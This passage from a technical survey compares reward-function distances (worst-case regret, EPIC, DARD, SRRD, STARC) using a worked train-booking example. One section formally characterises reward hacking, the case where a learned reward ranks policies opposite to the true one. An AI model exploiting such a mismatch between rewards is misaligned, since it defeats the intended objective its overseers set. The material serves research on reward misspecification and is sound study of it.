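Worst-case regret is therefore 96% of the range for Estimate A and 36% for Estimate B, while the best-response distances were 0 and 2. Worst-case regret is never smaller than best-response distance, because the switches it covers include the one from the truly best policy to the policy that is optimal for the estimate. A small worst-case regret therefore guarantees a small best-response distance, but the reverse does not hold, as Estimate A shows.

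### Soundness and completeness

Finding the worst switch requires searching over pairs of policies. A distance computed from the two reward functions is a good substitute if it is small exactly when worst-case regret is small. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues split this requirement into two conditions on a pseudometric d.

The distance is *sound* if there is a positive constant U such that, for any two rewards R₁ and R₂ and any two policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

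J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

It is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

Completeness also requires the distance between any two rewards to be zero when each reward gives all policies the same value. The range is zero in that case, so any distance would satisfy the inequality.

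If a distance d is sound, a small value rules out large losses, and if it is complete, a large value means that some switch would cause a large loss. Together, the two conditions give L × d ≤ W ≤ U × d, where W is the worst-case regret as a share of the range.

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A distance of 0 between all rewards is complete because it is never positive, but it is useless. A distance of 1 between any two rewards with different policy orderings, and 0 otherwise, is sound with U = 1, since no loss can exceed the whole range. But it gives the maximum distance to an estimate that is wrong in the third decimal place. Ordinary L2 distance fails both conditions because it depends on the scale of the rewards. The best-response distance is not a pseudometric, and it also fails the soundness inequality. Estimate A has a distance of 0 but a worst-case regret of 9.6, so no constant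 U can satisfy the inequality.

The constants matter in practice. A distance of 0.01 guarantees a loss of at most 1% of the range if U is 1, but it guarantees nothing if U is 100.

### Two rewards that never disagree

One might hope to avoid measuring harm altogether by finding a learned reward that is less detailed than the true one and never contradicts it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues show that this is almost impossible. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in strictly opposite ways:

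J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders, though one reward may rank two policies equally where the other does not. The main theorem is that two unhackable rewards either order all the available policies the same way, or at least one of them gives every available policy the same value. The theorem assumes that the set of available policies contains an open set, meaning roughly that it includes some policy along with every small change to that policy's action probabilities. The set of all policies meets this condition in every finite environment.

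The reason is again that returns are linear in visit counts. If two rewards increase in different directions, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If the directions are exactly opposite, every change that raises one return lowers the other. To rule out such opposite effects, the rewards must increase in the same direction, or one of them must not vary at all.

The reward (10, 10, 0) simplifies the true reward by ignoring the difference between the two trains. The two rewards don't rank any pair of the three pure options in opposite orders, but they can disagree once mixtures are included. Taking the direct train 90% of the time and booking nothing otherwise earns an average of 9 under both rewards. The slower train earns 8 under the true reward and 10 under the simplified one, so only the true reward ranks the mixture above the slower train.

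Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if one excludes unlikely policies and considers only those within a small margin of optimal, or only those that nearly always take the same action in each state. It holds because both sets contain an open set.

This result does not hold for finite sets of policies. In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, which all matter equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never conflicts with the true reward. A reward that counts only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the robot can randomise, even the two-room reward becomes hackable, because it ranks a 50% chance of cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen for certain, and the true reward ranks them the other way.

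Skalse and colleagues also claimed that every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither equivalent nor indifferent, provided the finite set contains at least two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. The original condition fails when the set has only two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other. Any second reward must then rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent, the opposite way, which makes the pair of rewards hackable, or equally, which makes it indifferent.

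Some guarantees cover only a few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward is unhackable relative to just two policies, the optimal policy for the repaired reward and a reference policy. This rules out a strict conflict over how those two policies are ranked, but it doesn't cover other policies an agent might pass through during training.

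Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts policies that a learning agent would be very unlikely to find, and it treats a conflict over a trivial difference the same as a conflict over a disastrous one. Estimates A and B are both hackable, and so is (10, 8.1, 0), whose only error is that its value for the slower train is 0.1 too high. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a conflict only if the true returns differ by more than some threshold. Worst-case regret is the largest such difference, which is 9.6 for Estimate A, 3.6 for Estimate B and 0.1 for (10, 8.1, 0).

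## EPIC and DARD, which ignore reward shaping

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that avoids the search over pairs of policies. EPIC removes potential shaping from both reward functions and then measures how well the remaining values correlate. Correlation ignores scale, so two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling are at distance zero. Two later distances, DARD and SRRD, use the same method but with different transitions to remove the shaping.

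### Removing the shaping

For each transition from state s to state s′ by action a, EPIC replaces the reward with its *canonical form*:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

S and S′ are random states drawn independently from the same distribution, and A is a random action drawn from a distribution over actions. The evaluator chooses both distributions.

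The formula is simpler than it looks. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are random, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. The canonical form is then

R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

The terms γm(s′) − m(s) are potential shaping, with m as the potential. Subtracting the constant γm̄ at every step is also potential shaping if γ is below 1 and episodes never end. The canonical form therefore orders policies exactly as R does.

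Now suppose a designer has already shaped R with a potential Φ. Each term of the canonical form then gains an extra amount:

| Term | Extra amount from shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| E[γR(s′, A, S′)] | γ²E[Φ(S′)] − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[R(s, A, S′)] | Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S′)] |
| −E[γR(S, A, S′)] | γE[Φ(S)] − γ²E[Φ(S′)] |

These amounts add up to zero because S and S′ have the same distribution, so E[Φ(S)] = E[Φ(S′)]. The shaped reward and the original therefore have the same canonical form.

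A small version of the booking program illustrates this. It has two states, "no ticket" and "ticket", and two actions, "stay", which keeps the current state, and "switch", which buys or cancels a ticket. The reward R is 10 for each purchase and 0 otherwise, and γ = 0.9. The shaped copy uses a potential of 5 for "no ticket" and 0 for "ticket". All states and actions are equally likely in the random draws.

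| Transition | R | Shaped copy | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ticket → no ticket | 0 | −0.5 | −2.75 |
| No ticket → ticket | 10 | 5 | 2.75 |
| Ticket → no ticket | 0 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Ticket → ticket | 0 | 0 | −2.25 |

Under R, the average reward for leaving a state is 5 for "no ticket" and 0 for "ticket", so the overall average is 2.5. The canonical reward for a purchase is 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 − 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.75. In the shaped copy, the average is 2.25 for both states, and the same calculation gives 5 + 0.9 × 2.25 − 2.25 − 0.9 × 2.25 = 2.75.

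The cancellation works for any choice of the two distributions, but the choice affects how much an error in the reward for one transition alters the others. Gleave and colleagues show that an error of size λ in the reward for one transition (x, u, x′) changes the amount that EPIC adds to any reward by at most λ(1 + γP(x))P(u)P(x′), where P is the probability of each state or action in the random draws. With 100 equally likely states and 4 equally likely actions, an error of 10 changes this amount by at most about 0.025. If the draws are concentrated on a few states, an error there can change it much more. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad distributions.

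### Correlation and the coverage distribution

The second step compares the two canonical rewards by their Pearson correlation ρ, which is 1 when one rises in exact proportion to the other and −1 when it falls in exact proportion:

D(R₁, R₂) = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for ρ = 1, about 0.71 for ρ = 0 and 1 for ρ = −1. Without the canonical form, this formula gives 0.43 for R and its shaped copy, whereas EPIC gives 0.

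Two changes to single entries of R can be equally large in L2 distance but very different in EPIC distance. If the program earns an extra 10 for each cancellation, the EPIC distance from R is 0.05. If it earns the extra 10 for each step on which it keeps a ticket, the distance is 0.67. Under R, the best policy is to buy, cancel and buy again forever. This policy is still the best after adding the reward for cancellations, but adding the reward for keeping a ticket makes it best to buy once and stop.

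The correlation depends on the *coverage distribution*, which sets how often each transition is sampled. EPIC lets the evaluator choose this distribution. The examples above give every transition the same weight. In a large environment, an evaluator might use the transitions that a random policy produces.

An error on transitions outside the coverage distribution can go unnoticed. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate this. It matches the true reward except near one remote state, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. A random policy seldom reaches that state and an expert policy almost never does, so Mirage looks close to the true reward under either policy's transitions. A mixture of the two policies goes there often enough to reveal the error. If a distribution instead pairs states at random, most of its samples are jumps that no agent could make.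 Gleave and colleagues advise covering all plausible transitions but no implausible ones.

Skalse and colleagues note that if the evaluator draws states and actions from the same distributions in both steps, the canonical rewards average zero, so ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. EPIC is then half the L2 distance between the two canonical rewards after scaling each to length 1. But EPIC's definition allows the coverage distribution to differ from the one that produced the canonical form, and in that case this no longer holds.

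Gleave and colleagues also tried two obvious alternatives. The first correlates the total rewards of whole episodes. Shaping changes each total by the potential of the starting state, so if episodes start in different states, shaping can push this distance to almost any value. The second searches all shaped and scaled versions of one reward for the one nearest to the other reward. This distance isn't symmetric in general, and outside small environments the search is slow and only approximate.

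EPIC is a pseudometric, so a benchmark designer can build an accurate substitute for the true reward once and then compare many learned rewards with it with little extra effort. If the substitute is within EPIC distance ε of the true reward, each measured distance is off by at most ε.

### The regret bound and unseen environments

Let R₁ be the true reward, R₂ the learned reward, and π₁ and π₂ their optimal policies. Gleave and colleagues prove that

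J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 16K‖R₁‖₂ / (1 − γ) × D(R₁, R₂)

The left side is the best-response distance, and ‖R₁‖₂ is the L2 norm of the true reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches the behaviour of the two policies. At every time step, each policy's probability of making a given transition must be at most K times the probability of that transition in the coverage distribution.

The bound holds in untested environments because the distance does not depend on the transition dynamics or the starting states. EPIC compares rewards even on transitions that are impossible in training, since a new environment may make them possible. Only K depends on the environment. K is finite, and the distance computed earlier limits the loss in the new environment, as long as the coverage distribution includes every transition that the two optimal policies make there. Otherwise, there is no guarantee.

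The bound is general but loose. With a uniform coverage distribution, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. For the two-state program this is 8, so the distance is multiplied by 16 × 8 × 10 = 1,280 times the size of the reward. At the distance of 0.05 in the cancellation example, the bound is far more than any policy could earn. With 100 states and 4 actions, K can reach 40,000. The theorem is mainly useful because it guarantees that the loss goes to zero as the distance does.

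A large EPIC distance does not guarantee a large loss. Gleave and colleagues argue that no distance could guarantee this for every environment. Their example is an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever action it takes. If rewards depend only on states, every policy has the same expected return there, so using the wrong reward causes no loss.

### DARD and impossible transitions

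Comparing rewards on impossible transitions is a problem when one of the rewards is learned from data, because a learned reward is reliable only near the transitions in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data contain such a transition, so the learned reward for it is likely to be arbitrary. EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so its averages include the transition anyway.

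Such transitions can easily outnumber the real ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a 10 × 10 grid, which has 10,000 pairs of start and destination cells. An agent that moves one cell up, down, left or right at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions.

The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, therefore draws next states from the transition dynamics, or from a learned model of them:

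C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ]

Here S′ is a state that action A can lead to from s, and S″ is a state that A can lead to from s′. Shaping still cancels because the potentials of s and s′ disappear as they do in EPIC, and the last term removes the potentials of S′ and S″ that the previous two terms introduce. DARD then applies the same Pearson distance over a coverage distribution.

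The last term is a compromise because it uses the reward for moving from S′ to S″, which may be an impossible transition. S″ is a possible successor of s′, but not necessarily of S′. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* acknowledges this and argues that such transitions are at least much closer to possible ones than EPIC's are, because S′ and S″ both lie near the original transition.

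DARD is useful only if the dynamics stay much the same after training. Two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions lead to the same behaviour now, but they may lead to different behaviour once those transitions become possible. EPIC's wider sampling can detect that difference if the rewards are reliable on those transitions. DARD also works poorly where all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as with a robot that moves a tiny distance per step and gets more reward the closer it is to its goal. DARD compares each transition with its neighbours, so small errors in the learned reward can be larger than the real differences.

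### SRRD and missing transitions

Both distances assume that the evaluator can look up the reward of any transition the formulas require, but sometimes the evaluator has only a table of observed transitions and their rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues point out that the usual estimate of EPIC's averages adds up the rewards that are present but divides by the number that should be present, so a missing transition counts as a reward of zero.

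Suppose nobody has recorded the transition from "no ticket" to "no ticket" in the two-state program. Its reward in R is zero, so omitting it leaves the canonical reward for a purchase at 2.75. In the shaped copy its reward is −0.5, and omitting it lowers the canonical reward for a purchase to 2.39, so the two reward functions are no longer equivalent under EPIC.

Nyanhongo and colleagues measured this effect with eight states, a constant reward of 1 and random shaping. The canonical reward for a given transition should be the same whatever the shaping, and it was when all transitions were present. EPIC's estimates of it had a standard deviation of 2.84 when about a third of the transitions were missing, and 7.36 when about 77% were missing.

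Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, or SRRD, builds its averages from the states that actually follow each other in the data. Let S₁ be the successors of s′ and S₂ the successors of s, leaving out states where an episode ends. Let S₃ be all the states from which a recorded transition starts, and S₄ their successors. EPIC's formula with these sets in place of S and S′ is

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) ]

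Shaping no longer cancels completely, because the four sets can have different average potentials. What remains is

E[ γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄) ]

SRRD removes this remainder by adding four more rewards, one starting from each set:

E[ γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) ]

S₅ contains the successors of S₁, and S₆ contains the successors of S₂. The shaping of each added reward cancels one part of the remainder. The added rewards also introduce the potentials of S₅ and S₆, but these cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

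Only the last two rewards pair states that may not follow each other, so most gaps in the data affect only these. The data for these two averages can't be missing altogether, because every state in S₁ is also in S₄, so the recorded transitions from S₁ to S₅ count towards the average from S₄ to S₅. The transitions from S₂ to S₆ likewise count towards the average from S₃ to S₆.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper bounds on how much shaping can remain in each distance when data are missing. They measure the remaining shaping relative to the largest value the canonical reward could take. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the bounds are M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. The proof assumes that the data contain nearly all the transitions between states and their real successors, and that both rewards are given for the same transitions. The measure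 favours SRRD, because the largest possible value grows with the number of terms, and SRRD has eight while the others have four. A smaller upper bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller error in any particular case.

DARD and SRRD require more computation than EPIC. With 1,000 sampled transitions to compare and 1,000 state–action pairs for the averages, EPIC takes on the order of a million steps, while DARD and SRRD take on the order of a billion.

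### Why EPIC is neither sound nor complete

The most detailed criticism of EPIC is in the appendices of *STARC*, whose authors include Gleave. Skalse and colleagues first strengthen EPIC's regret bound to cover any change of policy that does not lower the return under the learned reward, not just the change between the two optimal policies. The loss in return under the true reward is at most a constant times the L2 norm of the true reward times the EPIC distance, whatever the transition dynamics.

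They object that this bound measures the loss against the size of the reward, whereas soundness measures it against the range of achievable returns. A reward can be very large and still have a tiny range of returns, because S′-redistribution can add large amounts to the reward without affecting any policy's return.

In the two-state program, for example, a ticket can never appear while the program stays put. Suppose R₁ and R₂ both pay 100 for this impossible event, but R₁ pays 1 for each purchase while R₂ pays −1. The two rewards order all policies in opposite ways, so an agent that optimises R₂ does as badly as possible under R₁. But the shared 100 dominates both canonical forms, and with uniform distributions the EPIC distance is only 0.008. Replacing 100 with 1,000 reduces it to 0.0008, so no constant could make EPIC sound. EPIC's own bound still holds because it grows with the size of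 the reward, which the 100 increases. Restricting the coverage distribution to possible transitions raises the distance only to 0.015, because the 100 still enters through the averages in the canonical form.

One defence of EPIC is that Gleave and colleagues designed it to be independent of the environment. In an environment where a ticket sometimes did appear by itself, both rewards would assign that event a far higher value than anything else, so they would largely agree. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this goal but argue that evaluators rarely need such independence, because anyone who cares about a particular environment can use its dynamics, and sampling transitions from it is enough. The defence is convincing when the evaluator has no idea where the system will run, but when the environment is known, an EPIC distance of 0.008 between opposite rewards is misleading.

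Skalse and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance between two rewards can be positive even when optimizing one loses nothing under the other in any environment, so EPIC's independence from the environment does not justify its incompleteness. Their proof uses a pair like the one in Skalse and Abate's counterexample, where one reward gives 1 for staying and 0.5 for moving and the other gives the reverse. With two states, two actions, uniform distributions and γ = 0.9, the EPIC distance between them is 0.36.

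### The objections to DARD

DARD uses the dynamics, but Skalse and colleagues doubt that it uses them well. EPIC's canonical form is always a shaped version of the original reward, but DARD's need not be, because its last term depends on s and s′ together, while shaping adds an amount that depends only on s′ and subtracts one that depends only on s. So it is unclear whether DARD's canonical form preserves the original policy ordering, or whether two rewards with the same canonical form must be equivalent. Applying the transformation twice may also give a different result from applying it once. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* proves no regret bound, so nothing rules out a pair of rewards with a small DARD distance and a very large loss.

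Skalse and colleagues also prove that DARD is not complete in some environments. In their example, every action moves the agent to the next state in a cycle of three. Two reward functions both give zero for these moves. For impossible moves, one gives 1 for the first action and the other gives 1 for the second action. Every policy gets zero reward under both, so the distance should be zero. With uniform sampling and γ = 0.9, the DARD distance is 0.998, almost the maximum.

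This example depends on how the evaluator samples transitions. Skalse and colleagues compute the correlation over independently drawn states, so their sample includes impossible moves. DARD's original definition allows any coverage distribution, including one made up of observed transitions. Both canonical rewards are zero on all three real moves, so the correlation over those moves is undefined, and an evaluator would naturally set the distance to zero.

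Better sampling doesn't make DARD complete, however. The pair of rewards at EPIC distance 0.36 shows this in an environment where every action leads to either state with equal probability. Each state's successors are then spread evenly over both states, so DARD's averages are the same as EPIC's. With complete data, so are SRRD's. The two rewards rank all policies the same way, but all three distances between them are 0.36 because the distances remove shaping but not S′-redistribution.

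## STARC distances and what they guarantee

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues designed to be both sound and complete. Like EPIC, a STARC distance replaces each reward function with a standard representative and compares these representatives. But a reward's STARC representative stays the same under S′-redistribution as well as shaping and scaling, so all rewards with the same policy ordering have the same representative. The two opposite rewards at EPIC distance 0.008 are as far apart as possible under STARC. The pair with identical policy orderings, at EPIC distance 0.36, has STARC distance zero.

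### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

An evaluator builds a STARC distance by choosing three functions. The first is a *canonicalisation function* c, which maps each reward function R to a canonical form c(R). It must meet three conditions. First, c must be linear, so that the canonical form of a sum of rewards is the sum of their canonical forms. Second, c(R) may differ from R only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Third, two rewards must have the same canonical form exactly when they differ only by these two changes. EPIC's canonical form fails the third condition because S′-redistribution alters it.

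The second function is a norm n, which measures the length of a canonical reward. Dividing by this length removes differences of scale:

s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R))

If every policy earns the same under R, its canonical form is zero everywhere, and s(R) is then also zero.

The third function is a metric m, which measures how far apart the two standardised rewards are:

d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂))

The metric m can be the L2 distance or any other metric within constant factors of a norm. For n, the evaluator can use the L1 norm, the L2 norm, the largest absolute entry or the range of returns, max J − min J. The range is a norm on canonical rewards, though not on all reward functions. Some nonzero rewards give every policy the same return and so have a range of zero, but canonicalisation sends all such rewards to zero.

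Each combination of c, n and m gives a different STARC distance. Any such distance is specific to one environment, because the transition dynamics determine which changes to a reward function count as S′-redistribution.

### Two canonicalisation functions

Skalse and colleagues call their practical choice *value-adjusted levelling*, or VAL:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′) ]

S′ is a next state drawn from the transition dynamics, and V^π(s) is the expected return of a policy π from state s under the reward R. Any policy works, as long as the evaluator uses the same one for every reward.

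The first and last terms add up to the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π. Subtracting V^π(s), the expected return from following π from the start, gives the *advantage* of the action. VAL therefore describes a reward function by the advantage of every action in every state.

This example uses the booking program that can try again after failing to get a seat on the direct train, with γ = 0.9 and a policy π that chooses each of the two trains with probability 1/2. The shaped copy below uses a potential of 5 for "no ticket" and 0 after booking. The redistributed copy gives 9 for every attempt at the direct train.

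| | Original | Shaped copy | Redistributed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a seat on the direct train | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Reward for a failed attempt | 0 | −0.5 | 9 |
| Reward for the slower train | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| V^π(no ticket) | 8.90 | 3.90 | 8.90 |
| Canonical reward for trying the direct train | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Canonical reward for the slower train | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

Under the original reward, an attempt at the direct train earns 9 on average and leaves a one-in-ten chance of still having no ticket. Its canonical reward is 9 − 8.90 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 8.90 = 0.90. Shaping lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s), so the potentials cancel. Redistribution doesn't change the canonical reward because the formula uses only the expected reward of each action.

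The other canonicalisation function, the *minimal L2 canonicalisation*, returns the shortest reward vector that shaping and S′-redistribution can produce from the original, where a reward vector has one entry for each transition. The rewards that these transformations can produce from the zero reward form a linear subspace, and every reward splits uniquely into a part inside this subspace and a part at right angles to it. The canonicalisation is the orthogonal projection that keeps only the second part. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding any nonzero vector from the subspace would make the result longer. Rewards for impossible transitions lie entirely inside the subspace, so the projection sets them to zero.

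With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 40,000 entries, but canonical rewards vary in only 100 × (4 − 1) = 300 dimensions. Skalse and colleagues note that minimal canonicalisation gives tighter bounds on regret, but they left it out of their experiments because it required too much computation.

### Estimating the distance from samples

A computer can calculate a STARC distance exactly in a small environment. In a large one, the evaluator may not know the transition dynamics, but VAL only requires sampling from them, which any system that learns by trial and error can already do.

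The evaluator fixes a policy, such as choosing actions at random, and trains a neural network to predict its value V^π under each reward. The policy must not change during this training. For a sample of states and actions, the evaluator then averages R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′) over sampled next states. This gives a sample of canonical rewards, from which the evaluator can estimate their lengths and the distance between them. The number of transitions does not matter, because for a vector v with N entries

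Lₚ(v) = N^(1/p) × (E[ |vᵢ|^p ])^(1/p)

where i is an entry drawn at random, and the factor N^(1/p) disappears when one length is divided by another. The same procedure works with continuous states and actions. An evaluator can also subtract the average canonical reward and use the Pearson distance, as EPIC does.

Skalse and colleagues add that V^π could come from a different environment, perhaps one designed to make it easy to compute. This works for shaping but not for S′-redistribution. Suppose the evaluator computes the value of always trying for the direct train in an environment where a seat is free only two times in ten. That value is 7.1 under the original reward and 32.1 under the redistributed copy. In the real environment, the canonical rewards for trying the direct train are then 2.5 and −20.25, although the two rewards are equivalent there. The guarantee holds only if V^π comes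 from the environment in which the evaluator wants to compare the rewards.

### The two estimates on the STARC scale

The choice between two trains and no booking happens only once, so there are no next states to redistribute reward over, and shaping can only add the same constant to all three rewards. The minimal L2 canonicalisation therefore subtracts the mean, and so does VAL if its policy picks each option equally often. The true reward (10, 8, 0) has a mean of 6, so its canonical form is (4, 2, −6). Estimate A, (10, 0, 8), becomes (4, −6, 2), and Estimate B, (8, 10, 0), becomes (2, 4, −6).

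All three vectors have the same length, √56 ≈ 7.48. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, take half the L2 distance between the normalised vectors, which puts every distance between 0 and 1. On this scale, the distances from the true reward are

Estimate A: ½ × √(0² + 8² + 8²) / √56 ≈ 0.756

Estimate B: ½ × √(2² + 2² + 0²) / √56 ≈ 0.189

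Estimate A is now four times as far from the true reward function as Estimate B. Under the best-response distance, A was closer, at 0 compared with 2 for B.

A distance of 0 means that two rewards order all policies the same way, and 1 means that they order them in opposite ways. Here, a constant reward is at distance 0.5 from any non-constant reward, because its standardised form is the zero vector. Two rewards are orthogonal if their canonical forms are at right angles, which means that they are uncorrelated. Skalse and Abate give the distance between orthogonal rewards as about 0.5, but by their own definition it is ½ × √2 ≈ 0.71. One of their proofs also omits the factor of one half when it converts a distance into an angle.

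With the correction, a threshold of 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as nearly orthogonal, corresponds to an angle of 60°, not 90°. They are still right to call this a large distance, because in a choice among three options, a learned reward 60° from the true reward allows a loss of at least 75% of the range.

### Policies as points and rewards as directions

A policy's *occupancy measure* η^π is the vector of its discounted visit counts, with one entry for each transition. The policy's return is J(π) = η^π · R, which is linear in η^π.

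The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners. In the travel example, it is a triangle whose corners are the three options. A policy that takes the direct train 80% of the time and the slower train otherwise lies on the edge between those two corners, a fifth of the way from the direct train to the slower one.

In this picture, a reward function corresponds to the direction in which expected return rises fastest. Any part of the reward vector at right angles to the triangle has no effect on the ranking of policies, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. Subtracting the mean removes exactly this part. The minimal L2 canonicalisation does the same in any finite environment, because the subspace it removes consists of the rewards under which all policies have the same expected return.

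Normalisation then leaves only the reward's direction. In the travel example, the standardised rewards lie on a circle, except for the zero reward, which is at the centre. Half the L2 distance between two rewards on the circle is sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between them. The table lists several learned rewards by their angle from the true reward.

| Learned reward | Angle | STARC distance | Best-response distance | Worst-case regret, % of range |
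|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 8.1, 0) | 0.6° | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |
| Estimate B: (8, 10, 0) | 21.8° | 0.189 | 2 | 36 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 49.1° | 0.416 | 0 | 80 |
| Estimate A: (10, 0, 8) | 98.2° | 0.756 | 0 | 96 |
| (8, 0, 10) | 120° | 0.866 | 10 | 100 |
| (−10, −8, 0) | 180° | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Worst-case regret rises with the angle between the two rewards, while the best-response distance goes up and down. The reason lies in the learned reward's *level lines*, which run at right angles to its direction and connect policies with equal learned returns. Moving along one of these lines also leaves the true return unchanged if the two rewards point in the same direction, but if there is a small angle between them, each step changes the true return by an amount proportional to the sine of that angle.

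### Why the guarantees hold

Every STARC distance is a pseudometric, because it inherits symmetry and the triangle inequality from m. Skalse and colleagues then prove four further results.

*The distance is zero exactly when the policy orderings match.* According to the equivalence theorem, two rewards order policies alike if and only if shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling can turn one into the other. Canonicalisation removes differences due to shaping and S′-redistribution, and normalisation removes differences in scale, so such rewards have the same standardised form. Conversely, if two rewards have the same standardised form, each differs from it only by these three changes, so combining them turns one reward into the other.

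*Every STARC distance is sound.* If two rewards differ by at most ε on every transition, any policy's returns under them differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ). This bound also applies to the standardised rewards. With finitely many transitions, all norms agree up to a constant factor, so there is a constant K such that every policy's two standardised returns differ by at most K × d.

Suppose an agent switches from π₁ to π₂ and its learned return does not fall. The learned reward can undervalue π₁ and overvalue π₂ by at most K × d each, so the standardised true return falls by at most 2K × d. Multiplying by n(c(R₁)), the length of the canonical true reward, converts this bound to the original units. The range of true returns is also a norm on canonical rewards, so this length is at most some constant K′ times the range. The loss is therefore at most 2KK′ × range × d, which gives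 U = 2KK′.

*Every STARC distance is complete.* The proof uses the geometric picture to show that there are two policies with a large enough loss. If the distance between two standardised rewards is d, the angle between them is at least a constant times d. Projecting them onto the directions of the polytope can shrink this angle, but only by a limited factor, because the projection never maps two different canonical rewards to the same point. The angle θ between the projected rewards is therefore also at least a constant times d.

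The polytope contains a small ball of its own dimension, with some diameter D. We can choose two policies at opposite ends of the ball that lie on a level line of the learned reward. Their learned returns are equal, but their true returns differ by D × sin θ times the length of the projected true reward. That length is at least a constant times the range of true returns, which gives the lower bound.

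The published proof uses the level line for every angle. This fails when the rewards are exactly opposite, because the true return is then also constant along that line. The theorem still holds if the proof treats angles above 90° as a separate case, in which the agent moves straight across the ball in the direction that lowers the true return fastest. This move raises the learned return, and the loss is D times the length of the projected true reward.

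In the travel example, the ball is the circle inscribed in the triangle, with a diameter of 0.816. The argument guarantees a worst-case loss of at least 0.816 × 7.48 × sin 21.8° ≈ 2.3 under Estimate B and 0.816 × 7.48 ≈ 6.1 under Estimate A. The actual worst-case losses are 3.6 and 9.6, because the worst switches start and end at the edges of the triangle.

*Any two sound and complete pseudometrics are bilipschitz equivalent*, which means that each is at most a constant times the other. Let W be the worst-case regret as a share of the range. If d₁ is complete and d₂ is sound, then

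L₁ × d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂ × d₂

so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Exchanging the two distances gives the bound in the other direction. If the true reward gives every policy the same return but the learned reward doesn't, the range is zero and the inequality is uninformative. But a pseudometric is symmetric, so the roles of the two rewards can be exchanged. If both rewards give every policy the same return, both distances are zero.

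### From a small distance to a small best-response loss

Worst-case regret is never smaller than the best-response distance, so soundness limits both. If π₁ is optimal for the true reward and π₂ is optimal for the learned reward, then

best-response distance = J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

This holds even if the learned reward has several optimal policies and the agent follows the worst of them.

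For a single choice among three options, the geometry of the triangle gives the constants. With half the L2 distance, the best possible values are L = 1 and U = 4/√3 ≈ 2.31. A STARC distance of 0.01 therefore limits the loss in the travel example to about 0.23. The bound for Estimate B is 2.31 × 10 × 0.189 ≈ 4.4, a little more than twice the actual loss of 2.

In this example, a small enough distance rules out any best-response loss. The true reward is 10.9° from the nearest reward that values the two trains equally, which corresponds to a distance of 0.095, so any estimate closer than that must put the direct train first. The guarantee is this strong only because there are finitely many options and the best one is clearly better than the rest. If the slower train were worth 9.99, a much smaller error could change the top choice, but the loss would be only 0.01.

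A small best-response distance does not guarantee a small STARC distance. Estimate A has a best-response distance of 0 but a STARC distance of 0.756, and other estimates that put the direct train first can have STARC distances of up to 0.81. No constant multiple of the best-response distance can bound the STARC distance, because that multiple is zero for all of these estimates.

This fits the ranking by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who place the best-response distance among their weakest measures and the measures that compare the full reward structure among their strongest.

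### How complete the answer is

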